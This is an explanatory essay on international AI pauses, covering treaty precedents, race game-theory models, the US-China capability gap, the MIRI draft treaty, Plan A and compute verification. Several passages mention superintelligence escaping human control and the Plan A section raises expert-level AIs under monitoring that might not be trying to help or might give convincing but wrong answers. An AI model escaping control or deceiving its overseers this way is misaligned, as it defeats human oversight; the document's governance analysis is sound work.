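The Biological Weapons Convention went further by banning the weapons for everyone. It came into force in March 1975 and now has 188 member states. It has no system for verifying compliance, partly because biological weapons programmes are harder to identify than nuclear ones (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The Soviet Union helped sponsor the treaty but broke it from the start, running a huge secret programme behind a network of supposedly civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

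Imperiale and Casadevall call the convention a remarkable achievement and note that nobody has documented a biological attack by one state on another in the 50 years since. This is evidence that states have refrained from using these weapons. The Soviet programme is more relevant evidence on whether a treaty can stop a determined state from developing something in secret, and it is discouraging.

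The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has the best results of the six. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that were used in refrigerators and spray cans and were destroying the ozone layer. Later amendments turned the limits into a phase-out. Every country eventually joined, and production of the gases it controls has fallen by about 99%. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out and paid poorer countries to switch. Cheating was also risky because CFCs can be measured in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

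### Comparing AI with the precedents

| Technology | How valuable it looked | Who could build it | How easily others could see cheating | Substitute | How long restraint held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | High, for research and medicine | Many biology laboratories | Fairly easily, through publications and funding | Other experiments could continue | Seven months, then strict rules that regulators relaxed |
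| Human cloning and heritable gene editing | Modest, with a slow payoff | Many laboratories and clinics | Hard before a birth | Ordinary fertility treatment and embryo testing | Since the late 1990s for cloning; broken in 2018 for editing |
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | Dozens of states | Fairly easily, because the plants are large | Protection by an ally, for some | Decades for most states; about ten are armed |
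| Biological weapons | Moderate | Many states | Very hard | Nuclear weapons, for the great powers | Broken from the start by the Soviet Union |
| CFCs | High, for industry | A limited number of chemical producers | Easily, by sampling the air | Yes, within a few years | Since 1987, with some cheating |
| Mirror bacteria | Low, apart from research interest | Nobody yet | Unclear | Mirror molecules made without living cells | Since 2024, but not yet tested |
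| Advanced AI | Extremely high | A few companies, probably more later | Large data centres easily; new algorithms hardly at all | Narrower or weaker AI, for many uses | No general pause so far |

AI's commercial value seems to be the biggest obstacle to holding it back. Maas observes that governments have found it easier to give up technologies that take a long time to develop, have an uncertain payoff and earn nothing along the way. By contrast, frontier AI companies can sell each new model and use the money to build the next one. CFC makers also had profits to lose, but they could sell substitutes for CFCs.

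AI Impacts notes that at several stages of the AI supply chain, only one or a few companies in the world can do the most advanced work. A government that wanted to stop frontier training would therefore have far fewer organisations to deal with than the NIH did in 1976. But it would have less leverage over them, because they have private money and do not depend on research grants. Cheaper methods could increase the number of developers over time, though AI Impacts expects a long pause to greatly slow the invention of such methods as money and talent move to other industries.

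Violations of an AI pause would be easier to detect than a secret germ laboratory but harder than a CFC leak. Inspectors could find a large data centre, but AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* warns that they might struggle to tell whether it is training a dangerous AI or updating a search engine. Once someone has trained a model, they can also copy it like any other file.

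How well weaker AI systems can substitute for more advanced ones depends on what people want from AI. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2024) argues that humanity can get nearly all the benefits it really wants from systems kept below a fixed limit on computation. That may well be true of medicine or office work, but a government that wants a decisive military advantage over a rival would not accept a weaker system.

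AI also differs from most of the precedents in the table in how much harm a single violation could do. He Jiankui's experiment affected a few children, and another nuclear state would make the world more dangerous without ending it. A single superintelligence that escaped human control might be a permanent disaster, so AI Impacts cautions that even restraint as effective as that on nuclear power might not be adequate. Among the precedents, only mirror bacteria carry a similar risk. Violating a temporary pause is a little less dangerous, because a violator who starts well short of superintelligence needs time to reach it, and others may notice before then.

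AI is also further along than recombinant DNA or geoengineering were when scientists held them back, and many people have already built careers on it. Harrison suggests that protests might have worked best in the 2010s, when universities still dominated the field and were more sensitive to public pressure than large companies are.

### Was the prize too small?

Sceptics say these cases look impressive only because nobody gave up much. Barnett and colleagues attribute past restraint to substitutes and slow rewards, and they regard nuclear weapons as the true test because nothing else can replace them. They also cite failures of restraint that seldom appear on lists like Grace's. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, but the effort collapsed within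 five years as the software spread online.

Encryption is a worrying precedent for keeping finished AI models from spreading, since they are software too. It is a weaker precedent for restricting the training of new ones, because anyone with an ordinary computer could run encryption software, while frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips.

In *The Coming Wave*, the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman argues that technologies useful across the whole economy spread by default. The Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727 and Japan shut out the world for almost 300 years, but both eventually gave way. Harrison replies that these are very long delays, and that even a short pause in AI might be vital. He also points out that individual tinkerers developed many of Suleyman's examples, whereas a handful of huge companies build frontier AI.

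Even researchers sympathetic to restraint share some of the sceptics' doubts. AI Impacts examined three technologies that societies held back despite benefits worth hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars: nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Geoengineering might prevent $1 trillion to $10 trillion of damage a year for a thousandth of that amount. But its benefits would be spread across the whole world, and no company could charge for most of them, whereas AI companies can charge for much of what they create. AI Impacts considers uncertainty about who would gain to be the main reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation.

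Sceptics are right that societies give up a technology more easily when they have little to gain from it, and that is a serious problem for any AI pause. But the availability of substitutes explains less about past restraint than sceptics suggest. The Soviet Union built biological weapons despite having an enormous nuclear arsenal, and Sweden gave up its nuclear weapons programme although it had no bomb of its own.

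In the 1950s, most Swedes and leading members of the governing party wanted Sweden to have nuclear weapons. The weapons were no less powerful a decade later, but Swedes had changed their minds about whether having a few would make them safer. How much people value a technology depends partly on what they believe about it, and evidence can change those beliefs. A government that came to think nobody could control a superintelligence would have much less to give up by not building one.

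None of the six cases shows two leading rivals forgoing a technology that both thought might decide the contest between them. The United States came close to forgoing the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 a committee of scientific advisers led by J. Robert Oppenheimer recommended against developing it, partly because they hoped to set an example. President Harry Truman decided to go ahead three months later, fearing that the Soviet Union would build a hydrogen bomb regardless, and by 1955 both countries had tested one.

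## If one country or company stops, will a rival go ahead?

Opponents of an AI slowdown now reason about China much as Truman did about the Soviet Union. In September 2026, after the heads of several American AI companies had called for a slowdown, President Donald Trump refused because it would let China catch up. He told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. The strength of that reason for racing depends on the winner keeping what it wins, so it is much weaker if a race might end with nobody in control.

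### When restraint can hold

Suppose two countries must each decide whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 50. If one races alone, it wins and gets 100, and the other gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. Any racing, by one country or both, leaves only a chance q that humanity survives, and everyone gets 0 in a catastrophe. Each country's expected payoffs are then:

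| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 50 | 0 |
| Race | 100q | 50q |

If the rival races, racing is always better, because 50q is greater than 0. If the rival holds back, racing is better only when q is above one half.

If q = 0.8, a country gets 80 instead of 50 by racing against a rival that holds back, and 40 instead of 0 by racing against one that races. So both race and expect 40 each, although each would get 50 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which trust alone cannot solve.

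At q = 0.3, a country that races while its rival holds back gets only 30, so neither wants to race if it expects the other to hold back. But if each expects the other to race, both race and get 15 each. This is a stag hunt, named after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag together but will settle for hares if they doubt each other. A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p should hold back too if p is greater than q/(1 − q). That threshold is 43% when q is 0.3 and only 11% when q is 0.1, so the more dangerous a race looks, the less a country needs to trust its rival in order to hold back.

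So which game the countries are playing depends on how dangerous they believe the race is, and one frightened government is not enough to prevent a race. Suppose one government puts q at 0.8, the other puts it at 0.3, and each knows the other's view. The first will race whatever the second does. The second then expects 15 from racing and 0 from holding back, so it races too, even though it believes the race will probably end in catastrophe.

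The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed arms races as both kinds of game in 1978, as Dasdan (2026) recounts in *The Tragedy of Productivity*. Dasdan argues that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma if the payoffs satisfy certain inequalities. He checked his proofs with software, but no proof can establish that real governments have those payoffs. He also notes that rivals who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation if they are patient and can detect and punish cheating. Successive generations of AI models might give them that chance, but the final step to superintelligence might not, because the loser may never get another round.

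In the example, losing is no better than extinction. Suppose instead that a country values a safe win by its rival at 40, and that humanity has a 60% chance of surviving if the rival races alone but 30% if both race. Holding back is then worth 24 and racing 21, so the country should let its rival win. Whether a country should race therefore depends on how bad it thinks losing would be, as well as on how much it values winning.

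### How competition reduces safety

Developers also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

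A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, as in the two-country example. A high µ means skill matters more than cutting corners, because precautions can never set a team back by more than one point.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster, but this only hurts the team if it was going to win anyway, which has probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en), which is the best level of safety for the team. If that figure exceeds 1, complete safety is best.

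This also explains why extra teams are dangerous. In a crowded race, a team that cuts corners will probably lose and never face the consequences, but the edge it gains is as useful as before. Putting µ = 2 and e = 1 into the formulas for each level of knowledge gives these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
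| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

This race becomes more dangerous when the teams know more about each other's capability. If two teams know nothing about either's capability, both choose complete safety. If they can see each other's capability, the leader takes only the precautions it can take without losing its lead, which means almost none when a rival is just behind. Discovering a large lead doesn't offset this danger, because the team would already have been as careful as possible without knowing about it.

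Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, more teams can reduce the danger, since only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. When enmity and the importance of skill are both low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and halving it cuts the risk for two fully informed teams from 42% to 23%. The practical advice is to build trust and encourage teams to merge. A national law that made several companies move at the same pace would have roughly the same effect as a merger.

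The finding about knowledge is easy to misapply because teams in this model cannot make agreements, so they can only use information about a rival to compete with it. Countries that want to limit AI together need that information to check on each other, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy makes trust harder to build. The danger probably arises when rivals watch each other closely without any agreement between them.

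### How long a leader could stop

A leader that stops keeps its lead for a while. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models two countries going through the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to surpassing the best human experts in every field. In the model, the takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, and the follower starts six months behind.

The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, or learning from what the leader has already done. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, about 10.6% in the main scenario, so it contributes less as the gap shrinks. If the leader stops, a follower that has relied mostly on diffusion therefore slows down as it gets closer. Its catch-up time, the time it needs to reach the leader's capability, is longer than its original lag.

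In a simplified version, the follower's own research has a constant speed a, diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month, and the gap is G when the leader stops. Then

catch-up time = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG/a.

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. The original lag was G/(a + δG), assuming the follower had been keeping pace. If u is 3.9, diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress, and the catch-up time is twice the original lag. In the full model, research speeds up as compute and capability grow, and diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. The follower then takes 12 months to catch a leader that was six months ahead.

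The leader can therefore pause alone for at most a year without the follower overtaking it. Gan calculated the chance of catastrophe for several policies, assuming that safety research continues during a pause. For his main results, he also assumed that the first country to complete the takeoff ends the danger from both programmes, perhaps by using its AI for defence. He separately calculated what happens if the other country keeps going until it completes its own takeoff.

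| | First finisher ends the danger | Both countries finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months, at the best time | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 6.7% | 79% |

If both countries paused for only 12 months, the risk in the first column would be 27%, only slightly lower than the 29% if the leader paused alone. On these assumptions, an agreement helps mainly by allowing a longer pause. The result seriously weakens the claim that a leader gains nothing by stopping alone.

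The second column seriously weakens the case for optimism about either kind of pause. If the follower goes on to build its own dangerous systems, a pause barely helps unless the follower also becomes safer. If the follower adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the 94% would fall to 47%. A country that pauses alone therefore has a strong reason to share its safety research with its rival.

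Gan specifies the follower's research programme in advance for these calculations, so they show what a pause would achieve if the rival carried on as before. They cannot show whether a rival would do that or would respond by speeding up or slowing down.

### Why some national rules backfire

A rule that makes one country's AI safer can make the world more dangerous if a rival is racing. Gan tested a monthly risk ceiling, which slows development just enough to keep the current hazard below a limit. Another rule requires researchers to use a model that is some months old, so that the newest AI does not immediately help build its successor. With no foreign rival, the ceiling lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the rule about older models lowers it to 68%. When a foreign follower is racing, the chance of catastrophe rises from 80% to 97% under the ceiling and to 87% under the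 other rule.

Both rules slow development most in the late takeoff, when the leader's systems are most capable and most dangerous. That gives the follower time to catch up, so the world has two highly capable and poorly understood systems instead of one. The follower's contribution to global risk rises from 13% in an open race to 47% under the ceiling.

Spreading the delay over the whole takeoff works better. If the leader devotes 5% of its compute to making AI more capable and 25% to safety throughout, the global risk falls to 41%. If it raises the safety share to 25% but takes that compute from customers rather than from capability research, the risk is 57% and its lead doesn't shrink. If it pauses for 12 months, gives all its compute to customers and does no dedicated safety research, the risk stays at 71% and it loses its lead.

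A leader can also slow down a great deal without being overtaken if it keeps about 0.85% of its compute on capability research, because Gan assumes that the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full pace. But barely keeping the lead still leaves a 67% risk, even with 25% of compute on safety, and nearly all of that risk comes from the follower.

### Why an agreement gets harder to keep

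During a mutual pause, the capability gap stays the same but chips keep accumulating. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A follower that secretly broke the pause at the start would need 12 months to match the leader's frozen systems. If it waited one year, it would need 8.6 months, and if it waited two, 5.7 months. A longer pause would therefore give the leader less time to discover the cheating and respond, even though neither country's AI had visibly improved.

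A country's incentive to cheat depends on how likely its rival is to discover the cheating within that time. In Gan's example, each country values cooperation at 2.5, an open race at 1.0, and cheating without a timely response at 3.2. If the rival discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both countries return to the open race. Cheating is therefore worth 3.2 − 2.2D on average, where D is the chance of timely discovery. Compliance is at least as good once D reaches about 32%.

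Shorter catch-up times require more intensive, and so more expensive, monitoring to maintain that 32%. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so it will not pay more than that for inspections. At Gan's assumed price, inspections good enough to deter cheating would cost more than 1.5 once the time available to respond falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

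| Scenario | Cooperation can last until |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Follower is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader | Never starts |

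Matched safety research makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable, so the countries will pay for more inspection and have less reason to cheat. The figure of 31.8 months understates the benefit of cheaper monitoring, because Gan's example is a 36-month pause and a country that started cheating after month 31.8 would not catch up before the agreed restart.

The same reasoning suggests that a 24-month pause might hold even at the baseline cost. A follower that began cheating after about month 17 would run out of time before the restart, and before then the other side would have more than the 6.9 months it needs. But Gan does not put a value on a smaller head start at the restart. A pause of several years lacks this protection, so it would need cheaper monitoring, faster responses or control over the growth of compute.

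Deterring a rational government also requires a lower chance of timely discovery than preventing a breakout does. If that chance were 32%, a government that miscalculated and cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

All these figures come from a scenario rather than measurements. The 18-month takeoff, the 75% chance of catastrophe without a rival, the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the national payoffs himself and says there is no evidence to base some of them on. The game also counts being overtaken as losing, although in the simulation an overtaken leader can still restart and finish the takeoff first. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain much less by cheating.

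The assumed level of danger also matters, because fear of catastrophe makes restraint more attractive, as in the stag hunt, but can also make the threat of punishment less credible. Gan's example uses milder risks than his simulation. With the simulation's risks, a race at the start of the pause is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, even after discovering a breach. The follower would know this, so the threat of a restart would not deter it. Safety research eventually reduces the danger enough to make the threat believable, but cooperation then works only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

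The shrinking response time is the more reliable result. Growing compute shortens it under every set of rivals Gan tried, and doubling the length of the takeoff moves the baseline date only from month 18.9 to 19.1. Negotiators should not treat a stable capability gap as proof that an agreement is stable.

### How far behind is China?

In most tests, the best Chinese models are four to nine months behind the best American ones, close to the lag Gan assumed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the Chinese company's June model roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from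 the previous December, a lag of six months overall. In cyberattack skills, the lag was about four months.

Other measures make the countries look nearly equal. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reported a gap of 2.7%, from Stanford's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October. Percentages like these can hide large differences, because two models may do equally well on a test that has become too easy for both. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 91% on graduate-level science questions and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. When the models had to rewrite whole programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI had kept the programming test private, so developers could not have trained on it.

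Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, was uneven in the same way. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that it tied with one of OpenAI's leading models in a public text ranking and beat the standard version of a recent Anthropic model. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at cyber tasks.

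The gap may now be widening. In September, the researcher Samm Sacks called it "narrow and fragile" (Chan and Castillo, 2026, *As the world debates the risks of AI*). In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months, and pointed to export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation.

These tests measure how far China trails the leading American models while those models keep improving. They don't measure how quickly China could catch up if American development stopped, which is what a decision to pause depends on. They also compare only released models, so they may miss stronger systems that companies have not released.

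### How much of China's progress is copying?

Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, found that the practice had moved from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. In one early project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Distillation is legal and common elsewhere, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' output to build competitors.

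A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse on difficult cyberattacks. This fits Reuters' account that distillation can preserve selected skills but cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do.

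The dispute matters for a pause because developers cannot train a model on answers that a better model has not yet produced. In Gan's scenarios, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader if diffusion supplies 81% of its initial progress, 7.6 months if it supplies 41%, and 6 months if it supplies none. Diffusion includes published research and the movement of staff as well as distillation, so nobody can calculate China's catch-up time from the Reuters findings alone. But if the US official is right, China would take longer to catch up during an American pause than its present lag suggests. People who think China advances mainly by copying American models therefore have less reason than most to fear a short American pause.

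The researchers in Shanghai also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others to make breakthroughs.

Gan's calculations also suggest that a country planning to pause should first stop its knowledge from leaking. Halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. Chip controls mostly affect the follower's own research, and security at AI companies mostly affects diffusion. Gan doesn't estimate what either policy would cost or whether it would work.

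### How Beijing and Washington answered

China's government dismissed the slowdown calls of September 2026 as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", TechRadar reported. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interests.

Beijing was responding to a particular set of proposals. Amodei had warned in his essay that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world", and Beijing had little reason to welcome a plan that treated its success as a threat. Its reply is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat an offer of equal limits on both countries. A spokesperson's statement also may not reflect what Chinese AI researchers think. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that both governments have expressed concern about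 the technology's dangers.

Outside observers were also doubtful. John Strand, who owns an American security company, told TechRadar that limits adopted by individual companies or countries would be hard to maintain until China, the United States and the main developers joined the same talks. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) quoted an expert who thought an agreement could be harder to reach than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. Dasdan compared AI with past arms control on eight dimensions and, relying on his own judgment of each, rated AI the less favourable case on most of them.

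Trump's objection was not only about China. He also blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI and dismissed the fears behind it. A president who thinks a race is fairly safe faces the prisoner's dilemma, and would keep racing even if he were certain that Beijing would stop. Better inspections alone could not change his mind. That would take either a penalty for racing or evidence that the danger is greater than he believes.

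## What would an international agreement to pause have to contain?

Even if the United States and China both wanted to stop racing, they would still have to agree on what to forbid, how to detect cheating and when to resume development. Two groups have worked through these questions in detail. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published their draft treaty in November 2025. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind several of Gan's assumptions, published a rival proposal, Plan A. *AI 2040* (2026) presents the plan as a year-by-year scenario in which the two countries make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

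### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China and open to every country. They want global membership because they think a deal between only those two would fail within a couple of years, when the next closest country caught up. An Executive Council, at first made up of the two countries, would act only when both agreed. A technical body would organise inspections, and either country could veto its decisions.

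The draft measures the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Free of oversight |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and may use only methods on an approved list |
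| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model older than the agreement | Banned |

The last rule covers the 50 to 100 models that had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of them, so nobody can stop people from using those models, but a treaty might stop people from making them much more capable.

Each country would have 120 days to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it into a declared facility. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

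A limit on computation weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. Training it on 16 H100s would take two years now, but 27 days after three years of such progress. The transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress, and another discovery like it might come with little warning.

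The draft would therefore ban research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training across scattered chips, and more efficient AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

Countries outside the coalition would generally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If any country still seemed to be heading for superintelligence, members could start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could take the draft's "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and launching military strikes on data centres. The attacker would have to publicly explain its actions and stop once the threat was gone, and other members would promise not to retaliate. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and first give up or destroy its large chip clusters and chipmaking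 equipment.

These threats are believable against a small country, but carrying them out against the United States or China would mean one nuclear power attacking another, so the two countries would depend mostly on each other's fear of superintelligence. The inspection rules have a similar weakness, because a surprise inspection of a suspicious site needs the whole Council's consent. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, though doing so would look suspicious.

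The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems, experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence, and a globally monitored project is ready to proceed cautiously. Governments might also want solutions to mass unemployment and concentrated power. None of these conditions has a measurable test, and either leader could refuse to lift the ban.

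### Plan A

Plan A would let AI become far more capable than the MIRI draft allows. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told the legal publication Lawfare in August 2026 that the scenario assumes the US government follows the authors' recommendations, while other governments pursue their own interests and cheat when it benefits them.

The scenario's two leading countries declare where their chips are and temporarily stop training new models. They take joint control of the supply of new chips and move existing ones into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can enter. In the early 2030s training speeds up again, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. Companies still build and sell the models, but they have to publish how they train them. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said customers'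 conversations would stay private. Each country would regulate its own companies, with no single world regulator.

In the mid-2030s the countries would stop at AI about as capable as the top human experts. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the safety of this stage does not depend on the AIs being fully aligned. They would run in guarded data centres with outside connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Other AIs and people would watch everything they did. These AIs, possibly billions of them, would work on alignment. Around 2040, once people were very sure that the AIs were aligned, governments would give them final control over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons, and work on superintelligence would begin. If alignment were still unsolved, the pause could continue.

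Compute would keep growing during the deal, so any race that followed its collapse could go much faster than one today. To address this, the two countries in the scenario build their new data centres within each other's reach, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. Each side would expect to lose its new data centres if the deal failed.

### Why not stop completely?

The AI Futures Project uses the name "Plan S" for a complete and lasting halt. The MIRI draft is close to Plan S, since it would stop frontier AI from advancing until alignment is solved.

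Alexander gives three main reasons for not going too slowly. Treaties break down, as the limits on American and Russian nuclear weapons did after a few decades. A secret project would have more time to succeed. Chips and algorithms would also improve until a university's computers could train a dangerous model, and then inspectors could no longer find everyone who could train one. He therefore wants the world to get what it needs from a deal within a decade or two.

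However, Plan A brings the world much closer to superintelligence before anyone knows how to align one. It relies on expert-level AIs to find out how, which Scher and colleagues consider an irresponsible gamble. Early AIs of this kind might not be able to solve the problem quickly, or might not be trying to help. Kokotajlo himself puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if the world adopts Plan A. In the discussion after its announcement, the AI Futures Project called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

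The choice of when to halt depends mostly on how long two hostile governments can keep a deal and how much expert-level AIs would help with alignment. Someone who expects any treaty to collapse within 15 years has good reason to want those AIs working on alignment before then. Someone who thinks the AIs would produce convincing but wrong answers should prefer to stop earlier, even at the risk that the halt fails.

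### Finding the chips

Both proposals depend on chips being easier to track than ideas. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced ones. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on these chips. China is building its own supply chain, but its factories are also few and large.

Big data centres are hard to hide because they use so much power. One H100 chip draws about as much electricity as an average American home, and a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much as a small city. Satellites can see the power lines and waste heat. Some other industrial plants use similar amounts of power, so Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has secretly turned one into a data centre.

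Smaller clusters are harder to find but also take longer to do anything dangerous. Scher and colleagues estimate how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the banned level of training and how soon countries could register them:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | When countries could register them | Would satellites help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Yes |
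| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Somewhat |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | No |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | No |

The last row is hard to reconcile with the draft's 120-day deadline for registering every cluster above 16 H100s. Missing that deadline would matter less for the smallest clusters, because each would need about two years to break the main limit, but the largest sites would need inspectors almost immediately.

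### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors know where a data centre is, they have to find out whether it is training a new model or running a finished one. With the methods of 2025, training required chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model did. Inspectors could therefore connect the chips with cables that are fast enough for running a model but too slow for training one.

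A more flexible approach is to record the work and check samples of it. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which devices on the network cables capture the data passing through them. The system stores a digital fingerprint of each record, which would no longer match if somebody altered the record later. Inspectors then choose pieces of work at random and rerun them on isolated computers to see whether they get the declared result. If 1% of the recorded work were illegal and a rerun always exposed it, 300 random checks would be enough to have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation.

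No verification technology is ready for use between hostile states. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that countries could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would have to install special-purpose hardware and build a data centre that both sides trusted to analyse confidential records. Alexander expects the technology to take one or two years. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo, which hopes to supply some of the technology, describes a pilot on a single rack of Nvidia chips. A pause that began before the technology was ready would need inspectors living on site, and the MIRI draft would require any chips they could not check to be switched off.

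Cost is a smaller obstacle. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost several billion dollars and that each new data centre would cost perhaps 0.1% to 1% more. The Oxford report is much less optimistic about AI in mobile devices such as weapons, where it predicts severe political resistance to detailed rules. A limit on training would therefore be easier to police than a limit on how armies use AI.

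### Checking what researchers do

Research on new algorithms doesn't need visible infrastructure such as power lines, so the MIRI draft relies on watching people to find forbidden work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Inspectors could interview them, keep track of where they work and be stationed inside organisations whose projects come close to the forbidden areas. Whistleblowers and their families would get asylum abroad. A new method in the code of an approved training run would also suggest that somebody had been doing banned research.

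Inspectors might expose a large programme by counting chips. But Scher and colleagues admit that a few people could pursue a different approach to AI on ordinary computers, which this method would not detect.

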